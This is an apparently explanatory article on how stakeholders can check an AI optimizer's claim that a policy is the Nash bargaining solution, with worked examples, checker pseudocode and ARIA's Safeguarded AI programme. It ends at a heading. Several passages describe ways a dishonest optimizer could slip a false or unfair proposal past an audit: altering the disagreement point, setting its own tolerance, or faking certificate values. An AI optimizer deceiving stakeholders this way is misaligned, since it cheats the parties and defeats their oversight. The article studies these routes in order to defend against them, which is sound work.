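# Independent auditing of optimality certificates: how each stakeholder can check a bargained AI policy without trusting the optimizer

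## What each party is asked to accept, and what a certificate is

An optimality certificate is data that accompanies the answer to an optimization problem and lets a simple program confirm that no better answer exists. Software engineers have long used certificates to catch bugs, but certificates matter more when the people affected by an answer have conflicting interests and do not trust whoever computed it. Suppose several parties (stakeholders whose interests count in the choice) agree to let a powerful program or AI system, the optimizer, pick one course of action for all of them. The optimizer returns a proposal with a claim, either that the proposal is efficient or that it is the compromise selected by the formula the parties agreed on. A party that cannot test the claim has to trust whoever runs the optimizer.

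### The problem the optimizer solves

The optimizer works on a world model, which is a mathematical description of the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Each party submits a utility, which is a numerical score for outcomes. A policy's utility to that party is the expected score when the policy runs in the world model.

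The parties also need a fallback, called the disagreement point d, which lists the utility each party gets if they reach no agreement. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), a study of AI deployments that every stakeholder must approve, uses a similar idea. Each stakeholder has a minimum bar, which can be read as the value to that stakeholder of whatever would otherwise be deployed.

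A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy makes one party better off without making another worse off. *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (Ismayilov, 2026) defines Pareto optimality by comparing results. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one, and the Pareto-optimal results are those that no other result dominates.

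Many policies usually pass that test, and the parties will disagree about which to adopt. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For two parties A and B, the product is (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), and only policies that leave neither party below its fallback are considered. *Regime-Uncertain Data Transactions* (2026) uses the same product to settle terms between a sender and a receiver of data. Multiplying the gains makes the choice independent of the units in which each party scores outcomes. If B rescored everything on a scale ten times as large, every product would grow tenfold and the same policy would still have the largest product, whereas a sum would give B's gains ten times as much weight as before.

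Suppose parties A and B can choose among three policies, P, Q and R. P gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 2, Q gives them 4 and 8, and R gives them 5 each. The disagreement point is (2, 2). The parties also allow lotteries, which pick a policy at random with stated probabilities.

| Policy or lottery | Utilities (A, B) | Gains over d | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (10, 2) | (8, 0) | 0 |
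| Q | (4, 8) | (2, 6) | 12 |
| R | (5, 5) | (3, 3) | 9 |
| P with probability 1/2, Q with 1/2 | (7, 5) | (5, 3) | 15 |
| P with probability 1/3, Q with 2/3 | (6, 6) | (4, 4) | 16 |

The last row is the Nash bargaining solution. A's expected utility is 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4 = 6, and B's is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 8 = 6. The table lists only five of infinitely many lotteries, so it does not prove that 16 is the maximum, but a single inequality does.

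Without lotteries, neither of the other two policies dominates R, so R is Pareto-optimal, and Q has the largest product of the three. If the parties allow lotteries, every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable (the set of options becomes convex). R is then no longer Pareto-optimal, because (6, 6) gives both parties more. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* gives a practical reason to allow lotteries: often no single configuration of a system satisfies every stakeholder's constraints, but a distribution over configurations may.

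The even split between P and Q, (7, 5), is the difficult case for an auditor. It is Pareto-optimal, so an optimizer could correctly claim that it is efficient. But it is not the Nash bargaining solution, and if the optimizer falsely claimed it was, B would get one unit of utility less than under the true solution and A would get one more. B cannot detect this error from the proposal alone, because B is better off than at the disagreement point and no alternative helps B without hurting A.

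A party generally has to accept a claim about every policy the optimizer did not choose, and there are far too many to try. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are 4^20 policies, or about 1.1 trillion, not counting lotteries over policies.

### Certifying algorithms

Computer scientists have faced a milder form of this problem. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) starts with a program's user, who supplies an input x, receives an output y, and usually cannot tell whether y is correct. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, which is another word for a certificate. A separate program, the checker, reads x, y and w and accepts only if w proves that y is a correct output for x. In the bargaining case, x is the problem file, which holds the world model, the utilities, the disagreement point and a tolerance; y is the proposed policy or lottery;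 and w is the certificate. The tolerance is how far an answer may fall short of the best and still be accepted. An optimizer that rounds its probabilities to 0.333 and 0.667 reaches a product of 15.999996, and few parties would want to reject that.

Their first example is a question about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Can every point be coloured red or green so that each line joins a red point to a green one? If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring, and the checker checks each line. A "no" answer is closer to an optimality claim, because it rules out every possible colouring, and a graph with n points has 2 to the power n of them. A single closed loop with an odd number of lines is enough to prove it. Colours must alternate along the loop, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need to have the other colour. The checker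 confirms that the loop closes, that its length is odd and that all its lines are in the graph.

To accept that "no", a user has to see why an odd loop rules out every colouring, but does not have to know that every graph without a valid colouring contains such a loop, or how the program found this one. Checking can therefore be easier than finding. Whoever produces the certificate handles the hard mathematics and the long search, which may be, as McConnell and colleagues put it, "beyond the competence of the user to understand". The same is true in optimization. They cite the problem of pairing up as many points of a graph as possible along its lines, where the solution is complicated to compute but its certificate is simple.

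McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, covering most problems in an introductory course, and they list the duality theory of linear programming among the general ways to construct certificates. They also acknowledge that for many problems nobody has yet found a suitable certificate. They prove that every deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense with little loss of speed, but the construction is artificial and requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which an auditor of an opaque optimizer does not have.

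The idea was meant to catch bugs rather than dishonesty. Mehlhorn and Näher, two of the four authors, came to it after an error turned up in their own software library, in a routine that tests whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. The guarantee also holds against a dishonest optimizer because the checker's verdict depends only on x, y and w, not on who produced them or why. With a dishonest optimizer, though, each party must supply x from its own copy, since an optimizer that can alter the input can make a wrong answer pass the check.

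A rejection is less informative than an acceptance. It means that the output or the certificate is faulty, but it doesn't show which, because a correct policy with a garbled certificate fails the check just as a bad policy does. The party should decline the proposal in either case, but the rejection does not prove that anyone cheated.

### Soundness and the trusted base

The parties now depend on the checker. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and this property protects a suspicious party. A working checker must also accept valid certificates, since a program that rejected everything would be sound but useless.

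The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the checker's acceptance to show that the claim is true. It includes the checker's code, the compiler, the operating system, the processor, the theorem that links the certificate to the claim, and the problem file. The benefit of using certificates is that the optimizer is not on this list. An optimizer may have billions of parameters that nobody understands, while a checker may be short enough to read in an afternoon. McConnell and colleagues add that formally proving a short checker correct is realistic even when doing so for the program that found the answer is not.

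A proof assistant is software, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks formal mathematical proofs step by step. Its small core, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. A verified checker is one whose soundness has been proved in a proof assistant.

*From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of a competitive trading card game, shows this arrangement in practice. An untrusted Python program proposes Nash equilibria of the game, which are mixtures of strategies from which no player gains by switching, and Lean then certifies each claim. (A Nash equilibrium is not the same as the Nash bargaining solution.) The win rates are entered once, as exact fractions, to avoid rounding error. The lottery in the running example needs the same care, because standard binary arithmetic cannot store 1/3 exactly. The study also shows how easily a trusted base grows. Lean can settle a finite question of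 this kind by having its kernel recheck the result, but the study's pipeline uses Lean's other method, which runs compiled code whose result the user has to trust without that recheck.

### Where the demand came from

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a proposal by David Dalrymple (davidad) that readers were discussing by December 2022, would separate the parts of an AI system that people usually train as one. Some components would build a world model that humans could understand, others would help stakeholders state what they want in the model's formal language, and others would search for policies. A "bargaining solver" would then calculate each policy's utility to each stakeholder and select a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution. If the solution called for a lottery, the random draw would come from a public source that anyone could verify. A review process would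 then give stakeholders reports on the proposed policy and on where the world was heading without it, and they would decide together, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

The review in that draft is collective and based on reports. The draft does not describe how a single outvoted stakeholder could confirm that the solver's choice was the bargaining solution.

Dalrymple marked the draft as largely outdated in March 2024, after becoming a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the agency's £59 million programme of the same name, proposed "gatekeepers", AI systems that let another AI system operate only within agreed safety limits. Certificates, a concept Dalrymple took from McConnell and colleagues, are central to the design. Opaque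 AI systems would do the hard work of finding proofs, and a formally verified proof checker would determine whether they were valid. A footnote suggests that mutually distrusting entities might verify the results using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Bargaining also appears in the thesis, but separately from the certificates. The safety certificates bound the probability that a system does something harmful, while quantitative bargaining solutions are part of the work on how groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risk. Dalrymple did not ask for a certificate that a policy is the bargaining solution. This is a natural next step, because the reasons for distrusting an AI system's claim to be safe also apply to its claim to be fair.

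In October 2024, ARIA offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams under the label TA1.4, "Sociotechnical Integration". One of the open problems in its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), was how to explore the set of Pareto-optimal policies and find one that implements the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six funded teams, including one led by Markus Brill at Warwick on aggregating safety preferences and one at Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany on verifying AI safety while preserving privacy. The Warwick project produced *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which applies voting theory to collective consent.

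The programme then changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that a dedicated machine-learning team no longer seemed worth funding. Nora Ammann took over as director and rewrote the thesis in May 2026. The first version was written in the hope of a global scientific consensus that powerful AI could be developed inside gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged timely international agreement on this less likely and turned the programme towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Two older aims remained under TA1.4. One was bargaining solutions, now explicitly including cases where information about preferences is partial, and the other was proofs that still hold when one organisation passes them to another. The programme also kept its division of labour,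 in which AI does the searching and "the checker stays small and trusted".

### What exists so far

These documents set aims, but none describes a finished system in which parties audit a bargained policy. The programme's newest funding is for other work. As of November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects on proving software and hardware secure. Research outside the programme has not produced an auditing system of this kind either. *Bargaining Over Bias*, a 2026 conference paper, has simulated stakeholders negotiate the fairness settings of an AI system. It notes that in practice designers almost always set them unilaterally. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026) specifies what a certification layer for planning and negotiation would have to certify, including Pareto efficiency, but does not implement one.

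The nearest working system is probably Ismayilov's, published in November 2026. Its motivating example is an investor who wants the best trade-offs between risk and return from several asset managers, none of whom will reveal their portfolios. Each manager privately runs the same evolutionary search program, then publishes the risk and return of one portfolio the program found and a zero-knowledge proof that the program ran as agreed. A program on a public blockchain verifies the proof and adds the result to a shared list unless a listed result is at least as good in both risk and return.

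This system solves a different problem from the one the parties face. Ismayilov notes that a valid proof certifies only that the search ran faithfully. The search is a heuristic, so even a faithful run can miss better answers. The shared list guarantees only that no entry dominates another. If A and B's list held P, Q and R, all three would stay on it, even though the lottery worth (6, 6) is better than R for both parties. The system also does not choose among the listed results, so it involves no bargaining and has no disagreement point.

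### Four questions for an audit

Whether the checker's acceptance should reassure B depends on four questions, and a good answer to one does not help with the others.

A certificate lets each party check the optimizer's arithmetic. Suppose the optimizer returns the even split, worth (7, 5), and claims that it is the Nash bargaining solution with a tolerance of zero. This lottery has a Nash product of 15, but the maximum is 16, so no valid certificate for the claim exists and a sound checker will reject any that the optimizer supplies.

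The checker itself could be wrong. A careless programmer might write one that compares the proposal with P, Q and R but not with the lotteries. That checker would accept the even split, because its 15 is higher than the 0, 12 and 9 of P, Q and R.

A certificate can be valid for the wrong problem. Suppose someone changes A's entry in the disagreement point from 2 to 4, so that d = (4, 2). The even split then gives each party a gain of 3, for a product of 9, while the old solution's product is only 2 × 4 = 8. The even split is now the Nash bargaining solution, so the certificate is valid and a flawless checker accepts it, but B still loses the same unit of utility that it would have lost to a false claim.

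B has to run the checker, or find someone trustworthy to run it, and has to notice if the file has a 4 where there should be a 2. Anybody could spot that error in a file with three policies, but it would be harder to spot in a world model with thousands of states, written in a formal language. Ammann expects the burden of trust to fall on such specifications and assumptions as proof search improves. McConnell and colleagues had already insisted that the checker be simple and that the user find it easy to understand why the certificate proves the answer correct. They were writing for programmers, and there may be no programmers among the parties to a bargain over an AI policy.

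## What the certificate contains and what the checker computes

In the running example, one inequality proves that the lottery worth (6, 6) has the largest product of gains. The two parties' utilities add up to 12 under P, 12 under Q and 10 under R, so they add up to at most 12 under any lottery over the three. The gains over d = (2, 2) therefore add up to at most 8. If both gains are non-negative, their product is at most 16, which the lottery worth (6, 6) reaches. B can check this with three additions. The certificate for a bargained policy extends the same argument to any number of parties and to long sequences of decisions.

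### The test for the Nash bargaining solution

Suppose there are n parties and the optimizer proposes a point u, a list of utilities in which every party i gets more than its fallback d_i. Take any other achievable point v. Divide each party's gain under v by its gain under u, and add up the n ratios. The proposal passes if the total never exceeds n:

(v_1 − d_1)/(u_1 − d_1) + … + (v_n − d_n)/(u_n − d_n) ≤ n, for every achievable v.

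A ratio of 1.1 means that a party's gain would be 10% larger under v. A proposal therefore passes if, for every switch, the percentage changes in the parties' gains average zero or less. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) gives the condition in this form, for gains over a disagreement point. Researchers usually call it proportional fairness, a term from research on communication networks. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, apply it to machine-learning models that many clients train together. They explain that with two parties, if a switch would give one party p percent more, the other must lose at least p percent.

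The proof needs only the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the average of n non-negative numbers is at least the nth root of their product. Take any v that leaves no party below its fallback, so that no ratio is negative. If u passes, the ratios average at most 1, so their product is also at most 1. That product is v's product of gains divided by u's, so no such v has a larger product of gains than u, and u is the Nash bargaining solution. Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022) give this proof in two lines in *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions*.

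A point that passes is also Pareto-optimal. If some v made one party better off and nobody worse off, every ratio would be at least 1 and one would be larger, so the total would exceed n. Each party also gets at least 1/n of the largest gain it could have had among options that leave nobody below the fallback, because no single ratio can exceed n for those options. In the example, A could gain at most 8 and gets 4, and B could gain at most 6 and gets 4. Banerjee and colleagues prove a version for groups, which implies that no group containing half of the parties can switch to an option that more than doubles every member's gain.

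At (6, 6) both gains are 4, so the test is (v_A − 2)/4 + (v_B − 2)/4 ≤ 2, which simplifies to v_A + v_B ≤ 12. At the even split, worth (7, 5), the gains are 5 and 3. P then scores 8/5 + 0/3 = 1.6, which is within the limit of 2, but Q scores 2/5 + 6/3 = 2.4, so the even split fails. Because Q exceeds the limit, a small move towards Q improves the proposal. Moving a tenth of the way gives (6.7, 5.3) and raises the product of the gains from 15 to 15.51.

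That last step works whenever the achievable set is convex. If some v scores more than n, a lottery that gives v a small probability has a larger product than u. The true Nash solution therefore always passes, and an honest optimizer can always show that it does. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) describes the condition geometrically, with the whole achievable set on one side of a flat surface through the solution. In the example, this surface is the line v_A + v_B = 12, which runs through P, Q and every lottery between them.

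A claim of Pareto optimality alone is easier to certify, because the optimizer only has to find some positive weights under which no option has a larger weighted total than its proposal. The even split passes with equal weights, because 7 + 5 = 12. For a Nash claim, the optimizer cannot choose the weights, because u and d determine them and the checker computes them itself.

### Sequences of decisions

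Most world models involve more than one choice. Their standard form is a Markov decision process, which has finitely many states and actions and in which P(t|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state t. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use a version in which everyone shares the states, actions and probabilities, but each party i has its own reward r_i(s,a) for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. The value J_i of a policy to party i is the expected discounted total of that party's rewards from the start state. (Alamdari and colleagues also multiply the total by 1 − γ. A value of 10 at γ = 0.9 then becomes 1, so the parties must state d on the same scale as the values.)

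A policy may randomize in each state. Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state. These frequencies satisfy linear constraints, so they form a convex set, and each party's value is a linear function of them. The set of achievable utilities is therefore also convex, and any lottery over whole policies is equivalent to a single policy that randomizes state by state. So the Nash solution passes the test in every finite Markov decision process where some policy gives all parties a gain.

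Alamdari and colleagues are sceptical of maximizing Nash welfare because rescaling or shifting a party's rewards can change the result, and they prefer voting rules. Their objection applies to Nash welfare computed without subtracting a disagreement point. In the test above, changing the units or adding a constant alters d_i along with u_i and v_i, so every ratio stays the same.

The difficulty now is the number of policies. When the aim is to maximize a plain sum of rewards, a program can work backwards from the end and pick the best action in each state. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this shortcut fails for a fairness objective, since a product of totals doesn't split into separate steps. The auditor can still use the shortcut, because the proposed policy's values J_i determine fixed weights w_i = 1/(J_i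 − d_i). The test then requires that no policy have a larger weighted sum of values than the proposal, and a weighted sum does split into steps. The optimizer's job is harder, because it must find a policy that is best under the weights computed from that policy's own values.

The certificate consists of two sets of numbers. The first gives, for each party i and state s, the value U_i(s) of following the proposed policy from s onwards. Each U_i(s) must equal the average immediate reward under the policy plus γ times the average U_i at the next state. These equations have only one solution when γ is below 1, so U_i at the start state is the true J_i. The checker can therefore verify the values by substituting them into the equations instead of solving the equations itself.

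The second set is a number V(s) for each state, which serves as an upper limit on the weighted total that any policy can collect from s onwards. It must satisfy

V(s) ≥ w_1 r_1(s,a) + … + w_n r_n(s,a) + γ × (expected V at the next state)

for every state s and every action a, and V(start) must be no larger than w_1 J_1 + … + w_n J_n.

This is enough to prove that no rival policy can beat the proposal. By the inequality at the start state, V(start) is at least the weighted reward of the rival's first action plus γ times the expected V at the next state. Applying the inequality again at each later state shows that, after t steps, V(start) is at least the rival's weighted rewards so far plus a remainder scaled by γ^t, which goes to zero as t grows. So V(start) is at least the rival's weighted total, even if the rival remembers the past or randomizes. Since the proposal's weighted total is at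 least V(start), it is also at least the rival's.

A small extension of the running example has two decision states. At Start the parties can wait or choose P, Q or R, which give their rewards and end the process. Waiting gives no immediate reward and leads to a state called Later, where the only action, settle, gives each party 6.5. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 5.85 to each party, and the lottery worth (6, 6) is still the Nash solution. The weights are 1/4 each, and the certificate sets V(Start) = 3, V(Later) = 3.25 and V = 0 once the process has ended.

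| State | Action | Weighted reward | γ × V at next state | Total | V(state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | P | (10 + 2)/4 = 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Start | Q | (4 + 8)/4 = 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Start | R | (5 + 5)/4 = 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Start | wait | 0 | 0.9 × 3.25 = 2.925 | 2.925 | 3 |
| Later | settle | (6.5 + 6.5)/4 = 3.25 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

No total exceeds the V in its row, and V(Start) equals the proposal's weighted total, (6 + 6)/4 = 3. The certificate is valid.

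Suppose settling later paid 7 each. Waiting would then be worth 6.3 to each party, the lottery would no longer be the best choice, and no choice of numbers would pass every check. With the correct V(Later) of 3.5, the "wait" row comes to 3.15, which exceeds the V(Start) of 3. A dishonest optimizer could understate V(Later) as 3, but then the row below would fail. It could instead raise V(Start) to 3.15, but that would exceed the proposal's weighted total.

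### The checker's steps

The checker fits on a page. It should first confirm that the problem file is well formed, meaning that the probabilities for each action add up to 1 and γ is at least 0 and below 1.

```
read states, actions, P, r, γ, start, d, ε   from the problem file
read policy π                                from the proposal
read U, V                                    from the certificate

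for each state s:
    require π(a|s) ≥ 0 for every a, and Σ_a π(a|s) = 1
    for each party i:
        require U_i(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) · [ r_i(s,a) + γ · Σ_t P(t|s,a) · U_i(t) ]

for each party i:
    J_i := U_i(start)
    require J_i > d_i
    w_i := 1 / (J_i − d_i)

for each state s and action a:
    require V(s) ≥ Σ_i w_i · r_i(s,a) + γ · Σ_t P(t|s,a) · V(t)

require V(start) ≤ Σ_i w_i · J_i + ε
accept
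```

Here ε is the tolerance, and the checker rejects the certificate as soon as a "require" line fails. The program does no searching. For two parties, it uses each transition probability three times, for U_A, U_B and V. The model with 20 states and four actions has about 1.1 trillion policies. If every action can lead to any state, there are 1,600 transitions, and the check takes about 5,400 multiplications. The certificate holds 60 numbers. Both the work and the certificate grow in proportion to the size of the model and the number of parties.

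A checker should print the state and action at which it stopped, so that anyone can redo the sum by hand. Suppose the optimizer claims that the even split is the Nash solution in the original three-policy problem. The weights are 1/5 for A and 1/3 for B, so the even split's weighted total is 7/5 + 5/3 = 46/15. If the optimizer sets V(Start) to 46/15, the checker stops at action Q, where the weighted reward is 4/5 + 8/3 = 52/15, which is larger.

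A rejection alone does not show that the policy is wrong. To show that, a party needs a rival policy whose ratios add up to more than n, such as Q, whose ratios add up to 2.4. Any party can search for a rival with its own solver, and the others can confirm the result by checking the rival's values U_i.

### How much the tolerance allows

With a tolerance of ε, a proposal passes if the ratios always add up to at most n + ε. Their average is then at most 1 + ε/n, so by the same inequality as before, no rival's product of gains is more than (1 + ε/n)^n times the proposal's. Banerjee and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the geometric mean of the parties' utilities.

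The rounded lottery, with probabilities of 0.333 and 0.667, is worth (5.998, 6.002). P then scores 8/3.998, or just over 2.001, so the proposal needs a tolerance slightly above 0.001. That guarantees a product within about 0.1% of the best. The true shortfall is about 0.000025%. The guarantee is looser because it has to cover every problem in which a proposal might get the same score.

The even split needs a tolerance of 0.4 to pass. If the optimizer could set its own tolerance, it could write 0.4 and the checker would accept the split. The tolerance therefore belongs in the problem file, where the parties fix it before they see any proposal.

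The parties should also set the tolerance with their own shares in mind, because one party can lose proportionally more than the product does. Suppose the only options were a policy worth (6, 6), another worth (6.089, 5.911) and lotteries between them. The second policy's product of gains is 15.992, only 0.05% below the best, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.001. But B gives up more than 2% of its gain. A party's worst-case loss shrinks with the square root of the tolerance, so halving that loss requires a tolerance a quarter as large.

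Some problems have no exact solution that a computer can write as a fraction. Suppose three parties choose between two policies, with gains of (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). If the first policy has probability x, the product of gains is x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is largest at the irrational number x = 1/√3. No fraction passes with a tolerance of zero, but x = 0.57735 passes with a tolerance of 0.000002. *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010) shows that, under mild conditions, an algorithm can approximate the Nash solution to any desired precision in time polynomial in the number of digits. An honest optimizer that gets close enough will also pass. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (2025) proves that, in the division of public budgets, an allocation with nearly the best Nash product nearly satisfies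 the proportional-fairness test.

### Exact fractions

Standard computer arithmetic stores numbers in binary to about 16 significant digits and rounds after each operation, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. If a row of the certificate has weighted rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 and V(s) = 0.3, the inequality is true, but a checker that uses standard arithmetic rejects it. Such a checker can also accept a false inequality, which is worse for a suspicious party. For example, it would accept 1 + 10^−17 ≤ 1 because it computes the left side as exactly 1.

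Even errors this small can accumulate over many steps. If each row is wrong by up to δ, the limit on the weighted total can be wrong by δ/(1 − γ), which is a thousand times δ when γ = 0.999. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also warns that floating-point arithmetic does not account for accumulated error. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) reports that commercial-grade optimization solvers occasionally return wrong results, partly for this reason, and its checker does all arithmetic with exact fractions. A checker that does the same has no rounding error to bound, so the tolerance ε is the only slack in the audit.

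Using exact fractions takes a lot of computation, but mostly for the optimizer. *Formally Verified Solution Methods* describes a fast unverified program that does most of the computation and passes its result to a verified program for a last step in exact arithmetic. In *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024), a verified program checked certificates for linear programs with tens of thousands of constraints. On larger systems, the limit was the solver, whose exact mode could not find a solution in fractions for the program to check.

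The bargaining certificate avoids most of this problem because inequalities leave room for rounding. An optimizer can approximate V quickly, round it to short fractions, and find the largest violation δ in any row. If it then raises every V(s) by δ/(1 − γ), all the rows hold exactly, and the proposal uses up a little more of the tolerance. The values U_i can be approximate too. If the checker requires only that each U_i(s) be at most the right-hand side of its equation, then U_i(start) is a lower bound on J_i, and the guarantee still holds with these bounds in place of the true values.

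### Farkas certificates for several objectives

Using the numbers V(s) as a certificate is an instance of a general method for proving that something is impossible. Cheung and colleagues illustrate it with a small problem: minimize 2x + y, given that 5x − y ≥ 2 and 3x − 2y ≤ 1. Subtracting the second condition from the first gives 2x + y ≥ 1, so no solution can go below 1. The certificate is the pair of multipliers, 1 and −1. Farkas' lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, there are multipliers that prove it. Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

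Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, used the lemma to certify answers about several goals at once. A typical query asks whether some policy reaches a goal with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error at or below 0.2. If the answer is yes, the certificate lists how often a suitable policy takes each action in each state. If the answer is no, the certificate has a weight for each goal and a number for each state, and these numbers obey nearly the same inequalities as V. Their algorithm looks for a "yes" certificate first and, if it finds none, looks for a "no" certificate, so in the worst case it solves two linear programs instead of one.

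The queries cover the probability of reaching certain states, the probability of never leaving certain states, and long-run average payoffs. They don't cover discounted totals, but a discount of 0.9 has the same effect as a 10% chance that the process stops after each step, so a modeller can convert one into the other. The paper doesn't deal with bargaining. Baier and colleagues let the algorithm choose any weights that work, which is enough to show that no policy gives both A and B more than 6. For a Nash claim, an auditor must also check that the weights are the reciprocals of the gains.

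Their tests used models of network protocols, a shared coin, dining philosophers and other standard cases, with between 184 and 14,727 states. Computing a certificate took between about 0.01 and 2 seconds on a desktop computer. Building the linear program usually took longer. For a 12,881-state model of how devices choose network addresses, building the program took 72 seconds and solving for the certificate took 0.05 seconds. Storm, an established program that returned no certificates, answered most of the queries in under 0.1 seconds, so certification was still slower, though the difference was small in absolute terms.

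Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to requirements on behaviour that never ends, such as a server answering every request. They represented probabilities as fractions and checked every certificate exactly. Certifying which groups of states a policy can stay in forever, one part of the work, added less than 25% to the running time on about 88% of 167 models. The exceptions, where the time nearly doubled or the program hit its ten-minute limit, had more than 15 million states or very many such groups. On 165 full queries, producing a certified answer often took at most twice as long as producing one without a certificate, but a few cases were much slower. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) describes fixed-point certificates for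 a single goal, which come with a verified checker.

Both of Baier's papers also extract small parts of a model that are enough to prove a claim, which would help a human auditor. The method works both for claims about every policy and for claims that a suitable policy exists, because it assumes the worst for the claim wherever the process leaves the chosen part. In the network-address model with 12,881 states, about 0.2% of the states were enough to prove a claim about all policies, but in one model of dining philosophers the proof needed every state. An auditor of an optimality claim could skip states in the same way if the proposal still comes out best when the skipped states are assumed to yield the highest possible weighted reward at every step.

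It would also be impractical to certify the entire Pareto frontier and let the parties locate the proposal on it. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) constructs models in which the number of corner points on the frontier grows faster than any power of the number of states, even with two objectives. The certificate for one point needs only n + 1 numbers per state.

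### Where short certificates run out

The checker works through a list of states, but some models have too many states to list. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) looks for a policy that writes a joint statement for people who disagree. It maximizes the Nash product over complete statements and derives a probability for each next token (a word or part of a word) from the result. The states are unfinished texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 texts of ten tokens, too many to store a V for each. Checking a random sample of rows is not enough when the optimizer may be dishonest. If one row in a million is false, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it.

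An optimizer could supply V as a formula instead of a table, but then the checker could no longer verify the inequality in a single pass over a list. It would need a proof that the inequality holds in every state. Researchers already use certificates of this kind, called supermartingales, for systems with infinitely many states, but the ones Baier and colleagues surveyed in 2025 do not handle several objectives. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) addresses another extension, to games in which an opponent also acts.

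If a neural network searches for the policy but the optimizer can write the result out as a table, the audit works as before. It is harder when the policy is itself a network and the claim is that no other setting of its parameters does better. *FedHV* (2026), a method for training one model for clients with conflicting objectives, does not claim to find a global Nash bargaining solution. The outcomes that a network can achieve generally do not form a convex set, and training is only shown to reach a point that no small adjustment improves, to first order.

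Convexity also fails when the parties forbid lotteries. Among P, Q and R alone, Q has the largest product, 12. But at Q the gains are 2 and 6, and P scores 8/2 + 0/6 = 4, twice the limit, so Q fails the test even though it is the right answer. Zhang and colleagues state the general rule that on a non-convex set, any point that passes is still a Nash solution, but there may be no such point. The checker remains sound but can reject some true claims. The parties can still use the certificate for lotteries, which shows that no lottery has a product above 16, to conclude that Q achieves at least three quarters of the best possible product without examining the alternatives.

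With three policies, a party can compare them all. In larger models, checking optimality is fundamentally harder. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) proves that deciding whether a policy that neither randomizes nor remembers the past can reach a given point is NP-complete, even with two objectives. If a point is achievable, the policy that reaches it is a short proof. But an auditor of an optimality claim needs proofs that points are out of reach, and if short proofs existed for every such point, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

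If randomization is banned, memory also matters. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that a policy that alternates between actions can dominate a fixed policy even when no other fixed policy does. Suppose one action gives A a reward of 3 per step, another gives B 3, and a third gives each of them 1. With γ = 0.9, always taking the third action is worth 10 to each party, but alternating between the first two is worth about 15.8 to A and 14.2 to B. The parties therefore have to specify in advance which kinds of policy are allowed. If they allow randomization, memory adds nothing in a model of this kind, and the short certificate exists.

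For discrete problems, the fallback is a longer certificate. Cheung and colleagues have the solver record its derivation as a list of statements. The solver splits the problem into cases, such as x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 for a whole number x, and derives a contradiction or a bound in each. The checker confirms one line at a time using a few simple rules. The list can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but each line is as easy to check as a row of V, and programmers have since proved that checkers for such proof logs are correct.

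## Checkers proved correct in a proof assistant

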